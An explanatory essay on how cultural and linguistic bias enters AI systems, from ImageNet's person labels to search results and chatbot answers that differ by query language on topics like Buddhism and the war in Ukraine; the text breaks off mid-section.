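# Cultural and linguistic bias in AI-mediated information: how automated systems come to label populations good or bad

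## How an automated system comes to judge a group of people

An automated system has a cultural or linguistic bias when it systematically treats people or subjects differently in ways that correlate with language, dialect, nationality or way of living. Researchers have found such bias in search engines, chatbots, filters that remove posts from social networks, and software that governments use to choose whom to investigate. All of these systems produce labels that sort people, groups or acts as better or worse. A label may be a word attached to a photograph, a place in a ranking, a flag on a message or a risk score. People set the standards behind these labels, many of them without meaning to.

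### ImageNet's categories for people

ImageNet is a collection of about 14 million photographs that computer scientists presented in 2009 for training and testing programs that recognise objects. It had nearly 22,000 categories, including 2,832 for people. Some named a job or a hobby, such as "trumpeter" or "beekeeper". Others were judgments, such as "bad person", "loser", "hypocrite" and "kleptomaniac". *Excavating AI*, a September 2019 essay by Crawford, a scholar of technology, and Paglen, an artist, described a child in sunglasses filed under "failure, loser, non-starter, unsuccessful person" and a pregnant woman asleep in an aeroplane seat filed under "snob".

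The headings came from WordNet, a database of English that psychologists and linguists at Princeton University began in 1985. WordNet groups words into sets of synonyms and arranges the sets in a hierarchy, so that a coffee table is a kind of table and a loser is a kind of person. A dictionary has good reason to include "loser", since English speakers use the word. But ImageNet's makers took WordNet's nouns and searched for pictures of each one, which turned "loser" into a claim about somebody in a photograph. The team removed entries whose definitions carried a warning such as "offensive" or "slur", but many harsh words carry no such warning.

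The team collected more than 160 million candidate images by sending each term to search engines, which at the time matched captions and tags rather than the content of an image. Over 50,000 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks, sorted them. Each worker saw a category, its definition and a batch of photographs, and clicked on the photographs that showed the thing named. Workers had little opportunity to object that a photograph can't show whether a person is a hypocrite.

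The maintainers later examined the effects of this procedure in *Towards Fairer Datasets* (Yang, Qinami and colleagues, 2019). The paper points out that people asked whether a picture shows something tend to answer yes, which let weak matches through. It also traces a stereotype to the search engines. Nobody can reliably tell from a face that a person comes from the Bahamas, so a search for "Bahamian" brought up people in traditional costume, which Bahamians wear only on special occasions. The workers agreed most readily on those pictures, so the category ended up with a tourist's idea of Bahamians, although no one involved had intended this.

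Twelve graduate students from four countries reviewed the 2,832 person categories and judged 1,593 "unsafe", either because the word was offensive in itself, like a slur, or because it might offend when misapplied, like "orphan" or "Zen Buddhist". Crowd workers then rated the other 1,239 from 1 to 5 by how easily each word brought a picture to mind. Only 158 reached the cut-off of 4. "Vegetarian" and "epidemiologist" fell below it. "Cotter", a peasant in the Scottish Highlands, scored 1.70, while "peasant" scored 3.36. Yang and colleagues concede that the ratings partly measure which words the raters knew.

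When Yang and colleagues announced this work in September 2019, they said they would delete the unsafe categories along with 600,040 images, about half of all the pictures filed under people. The eventual cut was larger. In March 2021, ImageNet (2021) reported that it had removed 2,702 person categories from the full collection, leaving 130. The update did not change the 1,000 categories used in ImageNet's well-known annual contest. Only three of those concern people (scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player), which probably explains why the other person categories drew so little notice for ten years.

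Crawford and Paglen welcomed the removal but doubted that "technical de-biasing" would solve the deeper problem, according to a statement printed in The Art Newspaper (2019). They argue in their essay that there is no neutral standpoint from which to build such a collection, and that deleting offensive words leaves in place the assumption that a person's character shows in a picture. The maintainers partly agree, writing that a "safe" category is only one whose name does not offend, and that it may still be impossible or wrong to infer it from a photograph. Their picture-rating test partly addresses the objection by removing "philanthropist". But "bridegroom" remains in the contest set, having scored a perfect 5.0 because everyone can picture one, even though what they picture depends on the weddings they have been to.

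The person labels are no longer in use, but newer models that rate images still raise the question of whose judgement should count. In *Jury Duty*, Lee, Sharma and colleagues (2026) had American and Chinese raters score 626 pictures of food, dress and buildings. Raters within each group agreed well, but the two groups' scores had a slightly negative correlation (−0.12), so no single set of model scores could match both.

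### Where a norm can enter

ImageNet's makers took in norms from a dictionary, search engines and paid workers. Norms can enter a chatbot or a risk score at more points than these, starting with the material its makers collect.

A chatbot starts as a base model, a language model trained only to predict text. Given some words, it assigns a probability to each possible next word based on its training text. If outsiders wrote most of the text about a people, the most likely continuation is the outsiders' account, even if no one deliberately inserted an opinion.

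Much of the text comes from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive that, according to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026), holds more than 300 billion web pages and adds three to five billion every month. It omits pages behind a login, including much of social media. Developers then usually filter it to remove duplicates and material that someone has judged "undesirable", such as hate forums and pornography.

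How much of this text is English depends on how it is counted. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) classifies 36% of pages with text in the August 2026 crawl as English only, 25% as English together with another language, and 37% as containing no English. *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* (Takase and Honda, 2026) assigns each page in a sample of 100,000 to one language and reports that 43% are English. *MECILDI V1 FIRST RUN ON TRANCO SERIES* (OBDILCI, 2026) reports a far lower figure, 22%, for the million most visited websites. OBDILCI says that older methods favour English because they handle multilingual sites badly.

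English makes up a far larger share of the text that models learn from than of any of these counts. Most developers do not publish the mix of languages in their training data, so Takase and Honda estimated it by having each base model generate 100,000 passages without a prompt and identifying the languages in the output.

| Estimated share of text | English | Chinese | Russian |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
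| Common Crawl sample | 43.0% | 4.1% | 9.8% |
| Llama 3.1 (Meta, US) | 92.3% | 2.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemma 3 (Google, US) | 74.9% | 3.1% | 1.3% |
| Qwen 3 (Alibaba, China) | 73.4% | 22.8% | 0.6% |

They checked the method on Llama 2, whose makers did publish the shares, and the ranking of languages matched fairly well (rank correlations of 0.77 and 0.80). That supports the order of the languages more than the exact percentages, and the models are small ones from 2024 and 2025. Still, even the Chinese developer's model seems to have learned mainly from English, and Russian, the second most common language in the crawl, is nearly absent from all three. English itself has more than one standard, and *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (2026) audits six widely used training collections, including Wikipedia and a set of unpublished novels, for bias towards American English.

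Visokay and colleagues estimate that 33% of English-only web pages contain text that a language model wrote or edited, compared with 17% of pages without English. Newer models trained on crawls of these pages therefore absorb some of any slant the older models had, most heavily in English.

The people who label training data apply their own norms, which differ from person to person. A moderation filter, for example, learns from posts that someone has marked as abusive or harmless. Yang and colleagues cite earlier research that found that how offensive people rated a word depended on whether they were native speakers of English, and on their gender and race. A majority vote settles such differences in favour of whichever group supplied most of the raters.

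Systems that score individuals calculate the scores from features, which are recorded facts about each person. Designers may leave out ethnic origin, often because the law requires it, but still include a proxy for it, meaning a feature that stands in for another. Skill in the national language is an obvious proxy, and it is one of the disputed features in the fraud scores that Rotterdam gave to welfare claimants. Deleting a proxy may also remove information that the designers legitimately want.

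The choice of what to predict is less visible. A welfare office wants to predict fraud, but it only has a list of the cases in which an inspector looked and found something. If inspectors have looked harder at one neighbourhood for years, the list will contain more cases from there, and a program that predicts the list perfectly will send inspectors back. Content moderation has the same problem, because the available records show which posts moderators removed, and moderators make mistakes.

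Most such systems produce a score, and the operator picks a threshold above which the system acts on a person or a post. A lower threshold catches more offenders but also flags more harmless people and posts, which are called false positives. For example, programs that try to detect AI-written text measure how closely a text's style resembles that of a language model, using style as a proxy for authorship. Visokay and colleagues report that in October 2026 the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review after a journalist said that a commercial detector had flagged nearly all of it. The author denies using AI, and the score alone is not enough to determine whether the flag was a false positive.

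Developers turn a base model into an assistant through post-training, in which they train it further on example answers and on ratings of its own answers. The norms it learns at this stage are partly deliberate, since the company writes guidelines on what a helpful or fair reply looks like, but raters apply those guidelines using their own sense of politeness and balance. Some of the raters are other models, and Lee and colleagues warn that a cultural bias in their scores can pass into the model being trained. There is also evidence that post-training creates some of the national preferences that chatbots show. Researchers can test which stage a preference came from by comparing an assistant with its base model, but most companies do not release their base models.

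The last place a judgment can enter is the question itself. A chatbot asked which of two cities has friendlier people will often reply that both have their charms. Researchers who want to see a leaning therefore use a forced choice, a test in which the model must pick one of two options and may not decline or call them equal. Kerche, Zook and Graham used this method in *The silicon gaze*, a 2026 audit of ChatGPT, and acknowledge that it suppresses ambiguity and nuance. The objection is fair, since a user who asks an open question may never see the answer a forced choice produces. The method remains useful because many practical uses also force a choice, such as when someone asks for one recommendation or a program needs a ranked list.

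The bare pick also hides how strong the leaning is. Where researchers can read a model's probabilities, they often report log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of the two options:

log-odds = ln(probability of A ÷ probability of B)

At log-odds of 0, the model gives A and B equal probability. At +1 the odds are about 2.7 to 1 in favor of A, or 73% to 27%, and at +2 they are about 7.4 to 1, or 88% to 12%. Negative values favor B by the same amounts. A model that gives A 51% and one that gives it 99% will both choose A if made to give their most likely answer, but their log-odds are 0.04 and 4.6. Outsiders generally cannot see these probabilities in a closed system such as ChatGPT, so they have to ask the same question many times and count the replies.

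### Facts, moral claims and words that mix them

Labels also differ in what it would take to prove them wrong. "This country has the fastest-growing technology sector" is a factual claim that people can check against figures once they agree on whether to count jobs or investment. "This is a bad person" is a moral claim, and people who hold different standards could not settle it with more photographs or statistics.

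Many labels fall between measurable fact and subjective judgment. Calling a city "safe" partly describes its crime and partly recommends it. Even the description depends on choices, such as whether a hundred stolen phones weigh as much as one murder, and whether danger to a tourist or to a local woman walking home counts for more. Calling people "smart" similarly depends on test scores and years of schooling, but also on a view of which abilities deserve admiration. Kerche and colleagues arranged their questions to ChatGPT along this scale, with the technology sector near the measurable end, "smarter" and "happier" people in the middle, and "more beautiful" people at the subjective end.

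Words that mix description with moral judgement cause the most trouble in practice because readers can mistake the judgement for a finding. ImageNet's "unskilled person", for example, sounds like a category from a labour survey. The maintainers' own word "unsafe" reflects what twelve students thought might offend, although it sounds like a property one could test for.

The mixture also affects measurement. A researcher can check a factual label against the facts and report an error rate. The closest equivalent for a moral label is its rate of agreement with human judges, which depends on who the judges are. With the two groups of raters in *Jury Duty*, a buyer who knew that a system agreed closely with one group could infer very little about its agreement with the other. A system can therefore be accurate on every factual matter and still apply one group's morality to everyone, and more data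 of the same kind will not reveal this.

### An invented example: one filter, two languages

A system can treat two groups very differently even when everyone accepts the rules and the only question is whether a message breaks them. In an invented example, a filter checks 10,000 messages from speakers of each of two languages, A and B, and 2% of the messages in each language break the rules. The filter catches 80% of those, but it also mistakenly flags 1% of the harmless messages in A and 5% in B. The difference may be because its makers had fewer examples in B, or because a word that is a threat in A is a joke between friends in B.

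| | Language A | Language B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Messages that break the rules | 200 | 200 |
| Of these, correctly flagged | 160 | 160 |
| Harmless messages | 9,800 | 9,800 |
| Of these, wrongly flagged | 98 | 490 |
| All flags | 258 | 650 |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 38% | 75% |

In language B, the 5% false positive rate applies to 9,800 harmless messages, while the 80% detection rate applies to only 200 that break the rules. As a result, three out of four flags fall on people who did nothing wrong. At a given false positive rate, the share of flags that are wrong rises as violations become rarer. If only 0.5% of messages in language A broke the rules, the filter would catch 40 of them and flag about 100 harmless ones, so 71% of the flags in that language would be wrong.

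The operator could truthfully announce that the filter handles 96.7% of all messages correctly. That average combines 98.6% in A with 94.7% in B and doesn't show the fivefold difference in wrongful flags. To find it, someone has to collect messages in each language that people who know the language judge harmless, then count how many the filter flags. Operators seldom publish such counts. Visokay and colleagues had an easier way to check their AI-text detectors. They could run them on pages from before 2022, when almost nothing on the web was machine-written, so nearly every flag had to be false. One detector they tried caught only 15% of the AI-written texts in its multilingual test, so they used it only on English pages.

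Raising the threshold for language B would reduce wrongful flags but also let more real threats reach the people who read B. Whoever sets the threshold makes a moral judgment for both groups about how many jokes it is acceptable to silence to avoid missing one threat.

The flags remain after the messages are gone. Someone who sees only the totals, 2.6% of messages flagged in A and 6.5% in B, may conclude that speakers of B break the rules two and a half times as often, although the example assumes that the two groups behave identically. If the operator trains the next filter on those flags without having people recheck them, the false difference becomes part of its training data.

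## The same search in different languages

A search engine selects pages before ranking them, and the language of the query strongly affects which pages it selects. *A "Perspectival" Mirror of the Elephant* (Luo, Puett and Smith, 2023) looks for language bias, a systematic difference in the information a system gives about a subject depending on the language used. The title refers to a Hindu fable in which six blind men each touch one part of an elephant and disagree about what the animal is like.

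The three Harvard researchers searched for "Buddhism" and a dozen or so related terms, such as "karma in Buddhism" and "Dalai Lama", in English, German, French, Italian, Spanish, Russian, Japanese, Korean, Chinese, Vietnamese, Thai and Nepali. They also tried political and historical terms, including liberalism, Marxism, colonization and Iran. Between March 2022 and February 2023 they collected the titles of the top 50 Google results and the top 35 YouTube videos for each term, along with the Wikipedia articles. They set the location to the United States throughout, so the results reflect what speakers of each language see there, which may differ from what people see in Bangkok or Hanoi.

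They did not sort the pages into categories. They translated the titles into English by machine, corrected the translations by hand and compared the words. All the titles in one language formed a single document, and each word in it received a weight:

weight = occurrences in the document × log(number of documents ÷ number of documents containing the word)

A word therefore counts for a lot if only the Thai titles use it and for little if every language's titles do. The similarity of two languages is the cosine of the angle between their lists of weights, which is 0 if they share no weighted words and 1 if they use them in the same proportions. For "Buddhism" on Google, the European languages formed a cluster at about 0.6, but the Asian languages did not cluster. On YouTube there was no cluster. The authors warn against taking the numbers literally, and most of their findings come from reading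 the search results.

### From "Buddhism" to "karma"

In every language, a search for "Buddhism" brought up pages on its history and basic beliefs. The English results also included retreat centres and educational channels, while the French and German ones leaned towards encyclopedias and world history. Several Chinese results were government pages setting out Communist Party policy on how monasteries should operate. Vietnamese results came largely from Buddhist organisations and described rituals and the life of a mendicant. The Thai results included a Facebook page on the difference between Buddhism and ghost religion.

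The results differed more between languages for "karma in Buddhism". Those in European languages mostly defined the concept. In Vietnamese, eight of the ten first-page results explained how to get rid of bad karma, and a Chinese page ranked around tenth explained why a pious, kind-hearted grandmother had been in a car accident.

Search results for people came closer to portraying them as good or bad. Chögyam Trungpa, a Tibetan teacher who attracted many Western students in the 1970s, also had a reputation for heavy drinking and promiscuity. English results focused on his books and meditation centres, while Chinese results included long articles about his conduct. English, French and German results for the Dalai Lama presented him as a Nobel laureate who advocates peace, but Chinese results mostly covered his conflict with the Chinese government. None of the top 20 Chinese videos focused on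 his teachings.

Searches for liberalism returned the most favorable results in English. Luo and colleagues found very little criticism in the top English results and no mention of neoliberalism, a word critics use for free-market policies they dislike. Results in French, German, Italian and Spanish contained a few critical articles, and searches in nearly all the Asian languages returned at least one page on neoliberalism. Luo and colleagues also name colonization and Iran as topics with the same problem but give no findings for either.

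Some of the differences may come from the translated search terms. In the paper's list, the Japanese and Korean terms for "Buddhist meditation" just meant "meditation", and the French for "karma in Buddhism" was "bouddhisme karmique", or "karmic Buddhism". A Vietnamese search for "solar system" brought up solar panels. The authors treat this as a cultural difference, but it looks more like an ambiguous phrase. The scores also lack a baseline, since nobody measured how much the results of two differently worded English searches would differ. Still, faulty translation can't explain why Chinese results for a man's name are mostly about politics.

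Wikipedia's language editions differed less in tone than in what they covered. The French article on Buddhism had a long section on whether it is a religion or a philosophy, and the Chinese article on Buddhist meditation discussed only Chinese Buddhism. In *Language bias*, a review for the Wikipedia newspaper The Signpost, Bayer (2023) objected that this part of the study was almost entirely qualitative, used topics clearly not chosen at random, and ignored earlier research on the same question. A later version of the paper cites some of that research.

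### Availability and ranking

One cause of these results is that some pages don't exist in the language of the query. The Nobel Prize website's biography of the Dalai Lama was always among the top five results in English, French and German, but it had no Chinese version and did not appear in Chinese searches. Wikipedia has a similar problem, because its contributors rarely cite sources in other languages.

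In other cases the page exists but the search engine ranks it low. The English page "18 Ways to Create Good Karma" offers the kind of practical advice that filled the first page of results in Vietnamese, but it ranked about 150th in English. Luo and colleagues suggest that Google's ranking reflects the interests of the majority in each language, as well as the efforts of governments and large organisations that know how to push their pages up. They inferred this from the results, as they had no access to the ranking system.

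Luo and colleagues also tested the 13 February 2023 version of ChatGPT, which answered from its training alone, and repeated each question five times in new chat windows. ChatGPT, by contrast, gave almost the same answer to "Who is Amitabha Buddha?" in every language. The answer was close to the top English results on Google and left out the advice on chanting his name that was prominent in Chinese searches. ChatGPT also described liberalism in terms of individual liberty, equality and freedom whatever the language of the question. The researchers attribute this Anglo-American view to mostly English training data, which is plausible, but they did not test it.

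Microsoft had meanwhile built ChatGPT into its search engine, Bing, and this version looked up pages in the user's language before answering. On 1 March 2023 it called Buddhism "a religion and philosophy" in English and "an atheist religion" in Thai. Its English definition of liberalism cited the English Wikipedia and Britannica, and its Chinese one cited the Chinese Wikipedia and the Chinese sites Baidu Baike and Zhihu. Once it could search, the chatbot gave each language its own view instead of giving everyone the English one.

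### What AI search cites now

Today's assistants that search the web work more like the Bing version. They rewrite the user's question as one or more search queries, fetch pages and write an answer from them. *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) reports that most of the variation in which sources they cite arises when they fetch pages. It also finds that the pages they fetch do not simply follow ordinary search rankings, so the Google results of 2022 are an imperfect guide to what these assistants fetch.

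Few studies have measured how results differ between languages, and the best recent one concerns mental health. For *Sources of Truth* (2026), Nguyen, Noorily and colleagues put three questions in seven languages to the free versions of ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google's AI Overview, the summary above Google's search results, in June and July 2026 and recorded every source cited. For Japanese and Spanish, 38.0% of citations went to sites with the web ending of a country where people speak the language, such as .jp for Japan. The figure was 20.8% for Ukrainian and Hindi, and 3.3% for Nepali and Twi, a language of Ghana.

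Many of the other citations led to pages in the user's language on foreign or international sites. Counting these raised the share from 11.3% to 46.2% for Spanish and from 2.5% to 37.6% for Twi. The systems often sent Spanish speakers to the Spanish pages of MedlinePlus, a US government health site. These pages are readable and probably accurate, but they describe American medicine. The measure also counts a page translated from English into Twi as a Twi page. Nguyen and colleagues also found that ChatGPT cited an average of 17.5 sources per answer in English and 4.3 in Twi, and that a third of its Twi answers cited none. Perplexity cited about the same number in every language.

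Three health questions can't show how AI search portrays a country. *How five AI models source Iran-related information in Persian*, a small audit by the Persian-language fact-checking service Factnameh, examines Iran, which Luo and colleagues only named. Native speakers asked the late-2025 versions of five assistants, with web search on, about subjects such as protests, the economy and the compulsory hijab. The assistants drew on very different sources for the same Persian questions. ChatGPT's most frequent sources included The Guardian, Euronews and Al Jazeera English, and Claude's included Freedom House and Human Rights Watch. Google's Gemini relied on Persian outlets such as BBC Persian and Radio Zamaneh and cited no international media.

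State-aligned outlets made up 2% of ChatGPT's sources and 16% of those used by DeepSeek, a Chinese model. Factnameh calls the work a pilot and does not claim statistical certainty. Its categories are also debatable, since it seems to count BBC Persian, part of a British public broadcaster, as exile media. But the differences are large enough to show that the sources a person gets now depend on the product as well as the language of the question. A Persian speaker who asks ChatGPT about Iran reads largely what foreigners write about it, while one who asks Gemini reads mostly Persian journalism from abroad.

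### When the documents disagree

Luo suggested a remedy in a July 2024 interview for the Harvard Gazette's *The answer to your search may depend on where you live*. AI Overviews could look through pages in all languages, identify the range of views and translate the main points for the user. This would work only if the model's output showed where its sources conflict.

Östling and Kurfalı (2026), in *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs*, tested whether models favor one language over another when sources conflict. They gave twelve language models collections of up to 34 news articles, about 25,000 words in all, and hid an invented fact in each of two articles. One article might state in English that John Delcroft was the original singer of a band called Cinderfax, while another stated in Chinese that it was John Ashwren. They asked the models for the singer's name,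 then swapped the languages, so that Delcroft was named in Chinese and Ashwren in English, and asked again. A model that switches from Ashwren to Delcroft has followed the Chinese text both times, while one that answers "Delcroft" both times is choosing for some other reason, perhaps the sound of the name or its position.

The texts were in English, Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish, and the researchers asked every question in all five languages. The models rarely mentioned the contradiction. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from December 2025, gave both names in 13 of 2,400 answers with the long texts and in none with texts of 1,000 words. The instructions asked for "only the full name". Without that instruction, GPT-5.2 gave both names in 1,113 of 3,000 answers on the short texts, so it still did not mention most of the conflicts.

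Östling and Kurfalı estimated the preferences across all twelve models using only the cases in which the answer followed the language. The table gives the ranges that contain the true log-odds with 95% probability, according to their statistical model. If a range includes 0, the direction of the preference is uncertain.

| Preference | 1,000 words | 25,000 words |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chinese over Russian | 2.53 to 3.96 | 2.54 to 4.17 |
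| English over Russian | 2.68 to 4.16 | 2.01 to 3.64 |
| Chinese over German | −0.27 to 1.05 | 0.11 to 1.52 |
| Chinese over English | −0.66 to 0.61 | −0.04 to 1.28 |
| Chinese over Turkish | −0.14 to 1.16 | −0.27 to 1.16 |

The preference against Russian is strong at every length. Even the lowest figure for English over Russian, 2.01, means odds of more than 7 to 1. The preference for Chinese is much weaker, and it appears over English only in the longest texts. It also depends on averaging models that disagree. GPT-5.2 followed English over Chinese 72 times and Chinese over English 5 times, but the average gives it the same weight as each of the other models, most of which were small. Chinese and Western models showed broadly similar patterns, though the Chinese ones leaned slightly against English.

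The paper's statement that something other than language decided at least 90% of cases seems to be a mistake. It compares the count for a single pair of languages with 1,200, the number of comparisons for all ten pairs together, but each pair had only 120. By the paper's counts for the longest texts, the answer changed with the language in about a third of all comparisons, ranging from 10% for the Chinese model Yi 1.5 to 54% for GPT-5.2. Some of those cases will be due to chance, since any change to a text can alter an answer, but chance would not produce a score of 72 to 5.

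The language of the question also mattered. When language decided the answer, Meta's Llama 3.1 took the name from the Russian article 96% of the time if the question was in Russian, and at most 2% of the time if it was in any other language. A Russian speaker and a German speaker could therefore give this model the same file and get different facts. GPT-5.2 took the name from the English article at least 87% of the time in every language, which resembles ChatGPT's behavior in 2023.

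Nobody knows why Russian does so badly. The models found facts in purely Russian texts without a similar failure, so poor reading can't fully explain it. The amount of training text in each language probably isn't the whole explanation either, because the models often preferred Turkish to English. All the articles were machine translations from English about people with English names, and the reasoning models ran at their lowest effort setting, so real Russian reporting or a more thorough model might give a different result. The facts were also trivial and invented, but when the subject is a war, the language of the question can change whom an assistant blames.

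### Belarusian searches and Russian pages

Speakers of a small language may not get their own community's view even when they search in it. Belarus has two official languages, and nearly everyone there can read Russian, so a search engine has many more pages to offer them. For *Search Engines as “Globalizing Machines”*, Kravets (2024) collected 50,400 results from Google's Belarusian site for 42 queries about the presidential election of August 2020 and its main candidates. The results covered the two months before the election and the two months after. Even on this domestic subject, foreign outlets supplied 63% of the results for queries in Russian and 54% for queries in Belarusian.

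Searching in Belarusian thus helped a little. For queries in Russian, 23% of results came from sites tied to Russia's ruling elites, who supported the incumbent, Alexander Lukashenko. But 28.5% came from Western outlets, which Kravets argues gave Belarusians access to criticism that their own state suppressed. The share of foreign pages alone doesn't show whether a search engine has served a country badly.

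More recent evidence is anecdotal. In Search Engine Land's *The web is multilingual*, the search consultant Olya Ianovskaia writes that, in her experience, Google often "corrects" Belarusian queries into Russian and then answers in Russian from Russian sources, including in AI Overviews. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens.

Censorship can make the problem worse. When the authorities block a news site, Google's software treats it as a broken link and lowers its rank, according to Pozirk's *European Commission urges Google to promote independent Belarusian media*. A government that bans a newspaper at home can therefore push it down in an American company's search results without asking the company to do so. When Belarusian journalists complained, Google replied that "this is how their algorithms work", according to the head of a journalists' organisation in Pozirk's *Independent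 reporters accuse Google of warmongering*.

### Is this what users want?

The obvious defence of the language filter is that people want pages they can read, and usually pages about where they live. Kravets cites a study of image searches about COVID-19 in which 93% of the results in Italy were local when the query was in Italian, but only 11% when it was in English. Most Italians looking for the rules on masks would have wanted the local results. Luo accepts this defence for practical matters such as visa requirements, and says the filter made sense before good machine translation existed.

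The defence also applies to much of the Buddhism study. A Vietnamese Buddhist who searches for karma probably wants to know how to resolve it, and an English speaker who has just come across the word probably wants a definition. Luo and colleagues call a platform biased if the language of the query stops it from representing the full range of topics and views in its collection. By that standard, almost any language filter is biased, even if everybody likes it.

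Ranking by relevance works less well when the question is about other people. Someone who searches for "Buddhism" in English to understand Vietnamese neighbours gets meditation centres, and learns mainly what English speakers find attractive in the religion. The ranking does harm here because it uses popularity among the searcher's own group to measure what is worth knowing about another group. The harm is greater when the two groups are in conflict, as with Chinese results on the Dalai Lama, because the missing pages present the other side's case. Readers can't easily notice the gap, since every page on the list may be accurate.

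How much this changes what people believe is unknown. Luo and colleagues warn of deepening social division, but they studied search results, not readers' beliefs. People also get their ideas of other countries from school, television and travel, and some read several languages. Luo and colleagues recommend translating a query, searching in the other language and translating the results back, though they say this takes the user a lot of effort. They also tried asking ChatGPT in English to use Chinese sources, which sometimes worked after much trial and error.

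## Which country a chatbot says is in the right

Chatbots can also describe the same event differently in different languages when they answer from training alone. For an early test, reported in *How user language affects conflict fatality estimates in ChatGPT*, Steinert and Kazenwadel (2025) picked 50 airstrikes at random and repeatedly asked GPT-3.5, in Hebrew and in Arabic, how many people each strike had killed. The Arabic estimates were 34% higher on average, according to the University of Zurich's *User Language Distorts ChatGPT Information on Armed Conflicts*. When asked about Israeli strikes on Gaza, the Arabic answers also mentioned civilian casualties more than twice as often as the Hebrew ones, and mentioned children being killed six times more often.

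Questions in Turkish and Kurdish about Turkish airstrikes on Kurdish targets produced the same pattern. In both conflicts, ChatGPT gave lower figures in the attacker's language and was more likely to deny that a strike had happened. In an earlier version of the paper (Kazenwadel and Steinert, 2023), the estimates were 27% lower in the attacker's language, with a margin of 11 points either way.

These figures are out of date, because GPT-3.5 is several generations old and today's assistants can look up a casualty count. The study also measured a gap between languages, so it doesn't show whether the Hebrew answers were too low or the Arabic ones too high.

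### The war in Ukraine in 112 languages

Much newer models still answer differently by language. For *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, Chupilkin (2026) gave twenty statements about the war in Ukraine to GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash in September 2026. Each model rated its agreement with every statement ten times in each of 112 languages, which produced 67,200 scores. The statements came in pairs. One said that NATO's expansion bore substantial responsibility for the outbreak of the full-scale war, for example, and its partner said the same of Russia's expansionist foreign policy. Chupilkin then calculated a balance for each language:

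balance = average agreement with the pro-Russian statements − average agreement with the pro-Ukrainian ones

The scale runs from −100 to +100, and negative numbers favour Ukraine.

| Language | Balance |
| --- | --- |
| Ukrainian | −70.5 |
| Swedish | −53.9 |
| Russian | −45.0 |
| Mandarin Chinese | −42.7 |
| Sango (Central African Republic) | −27.3 |

The models sided with Ukraine in every language, including Russian. Chupilkin gave each country the average score of its official languages, with negative scores favouring Ukraine, and the mean over all countries was −47.9. The score for Russian is close to that mean, and Ukrainian is the outlier. Answers in Mandarin favoured Ukraine slightly less than answers in Russian did.

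He then compared the country scores with three records of how people and governments reacted to the war. A correlation of 0 means that two measures have no linear relationship, and +1 or −1 means that their plotted values fall on a straight line.

| Compared with | Countries | Correlation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of the public with a favourable view of Russia | 35 | 0.569 |
| Failure to support Ukraine in six UN votes | 183 | 0.384 |
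| Government aid to Ukraine relative to GDP | 41 | −0.707 |

Where chatbots gave more Russia-leaning answers in a country's language, the public tended to like Russia better and the government tended to give Ukraine less aid. The answers shared about 32% of their variation with public opinion, 15% with the UN votes and 50% with aid (these shares are the squared correlations). All three relationships appeared in all three models, and removing any one pair of statements changed the results little.

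The correlations don't establish a cause. Poles and Estonians lived under Soviet domination, and that history could separately explain what they write about Russia, how their governments vote and how much they give. The correlations also don't show that propaganda reached the models, and Chupilkin says he did not trace any narrative through training data. They are also less precise than they look. His 95% range for the public opinion figure, 0.441 to 0.623, accounts for chance in the statements and answers but treats the 35 countries as fixed. A standard calculation that treats the countries as a sample gives roughly 0.29 to 0.76.

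Some of the scores may reflect a model's weakness in a language. A model that handles a language poorly may give both statements in a pair similar marks, which moves the balance towards zero and looks like a tilt to Russia. The country furthest towards Russia is the Central African Republic, at −38.3. Its official languages are Sango and French, and French must have scored about −49, slightly more pro-Ukrainian than the average country. The country's position therefore comes entirely from Sango, which has very little text online. Mali, the Maldives and Laos, which are also near that end, have official languages that are scarce online too. The translations were checked only automatically, so some statements may have become weaker in translation. This problem probably matters less for the comparison with aid, since most large donors speak languages that the models handle well.

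### State media in the training text

Chupilkin's preferred explanation is information warfare, in which each side publishes its account in many languages, the text ends up in training data, and models repeat it. Other researchers have found evidence for parts of this process. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) describes a collection of 118 million articles from state media in 114 languages. In some languages with little text online, state outlets supply a substantial share of all web data, up to 17.8% for Uyghur. The collection's definition of state media includes independent public broadcasters such as the BBC, but the collection still contains plenty of text that could slant a model. For example, Russian outlets write about the territory Russia controls in practice, while Ukrainian outlets write about the borders that other countries recognise.

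*State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that such text changes models' answers. Waight and colleagues report that models give more pro-government answers in the languages of countries where the media are less free, though they acknowledge that this result is correlational. They also found material coordinated by the Chinese state in training datasets, and according to Chupilkin's summary, an experiment showed that further training on this material can change a model's responses. Waight and colleagues also found that commercial models answered questions about China's institutions and leaders more positively in Chinese than in English.

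AI assistants that search the web may cite state media directly, even if it wasn't in their training data. *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (2026) examines seven AI systems and finds 5.3 times as many citations of Russian state media for prompts in Russian as for prompts in English. Across 16 countries, state-controlled outlets received 16.7% of the citations to a country's own media when users asked in the national language, compared with 6.0% when they asked in English.

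### Seven models before and after post-training

Companies also shape a model after training it on web text. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, argue that preferences between countries come mainly from this later stage. They studied seven pairs of models, each a base model and the assistant its developer made from it. Four pairs were Chinese: Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, Zhipu's GLM 4, Baichuan 2 and 01.AI's Yi 1.5. The others were Llama 3 and Gemma 4 from the United States and Mistral 7B from France.

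Bladon and Bent wrote 79 short accounts of invented disputes, ranging from border skirmishes to trade disputes. In one, a military aircraft from country A enters country B's airspace, and B shoots it down and kills the crew. A blames a navigation error, while B says the intrusion was deliberate. The researchers used every pairing of eight countries as A and B. The model had to name the country that had acted more justifiably, and the researchers recorded the probability it gave to each of the two answers.

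Swapping the countries' roles separates a preference for China from a view about shooting down planes. In an invented example, a model gives China a 90% chance of being in the right when the aircraft is Chinese, which is log-odds of +2.20. With the roles reversed, it gives China 30%, or −0.85. The average is +0.67, so the model favours China by about 2 to 1 once the effect of the facts cancels out. If the model's answers depended only on the facts, it would give the aircraft's owner 90% both times, and China's scores of +2.20 and −2.20 would average to zero.

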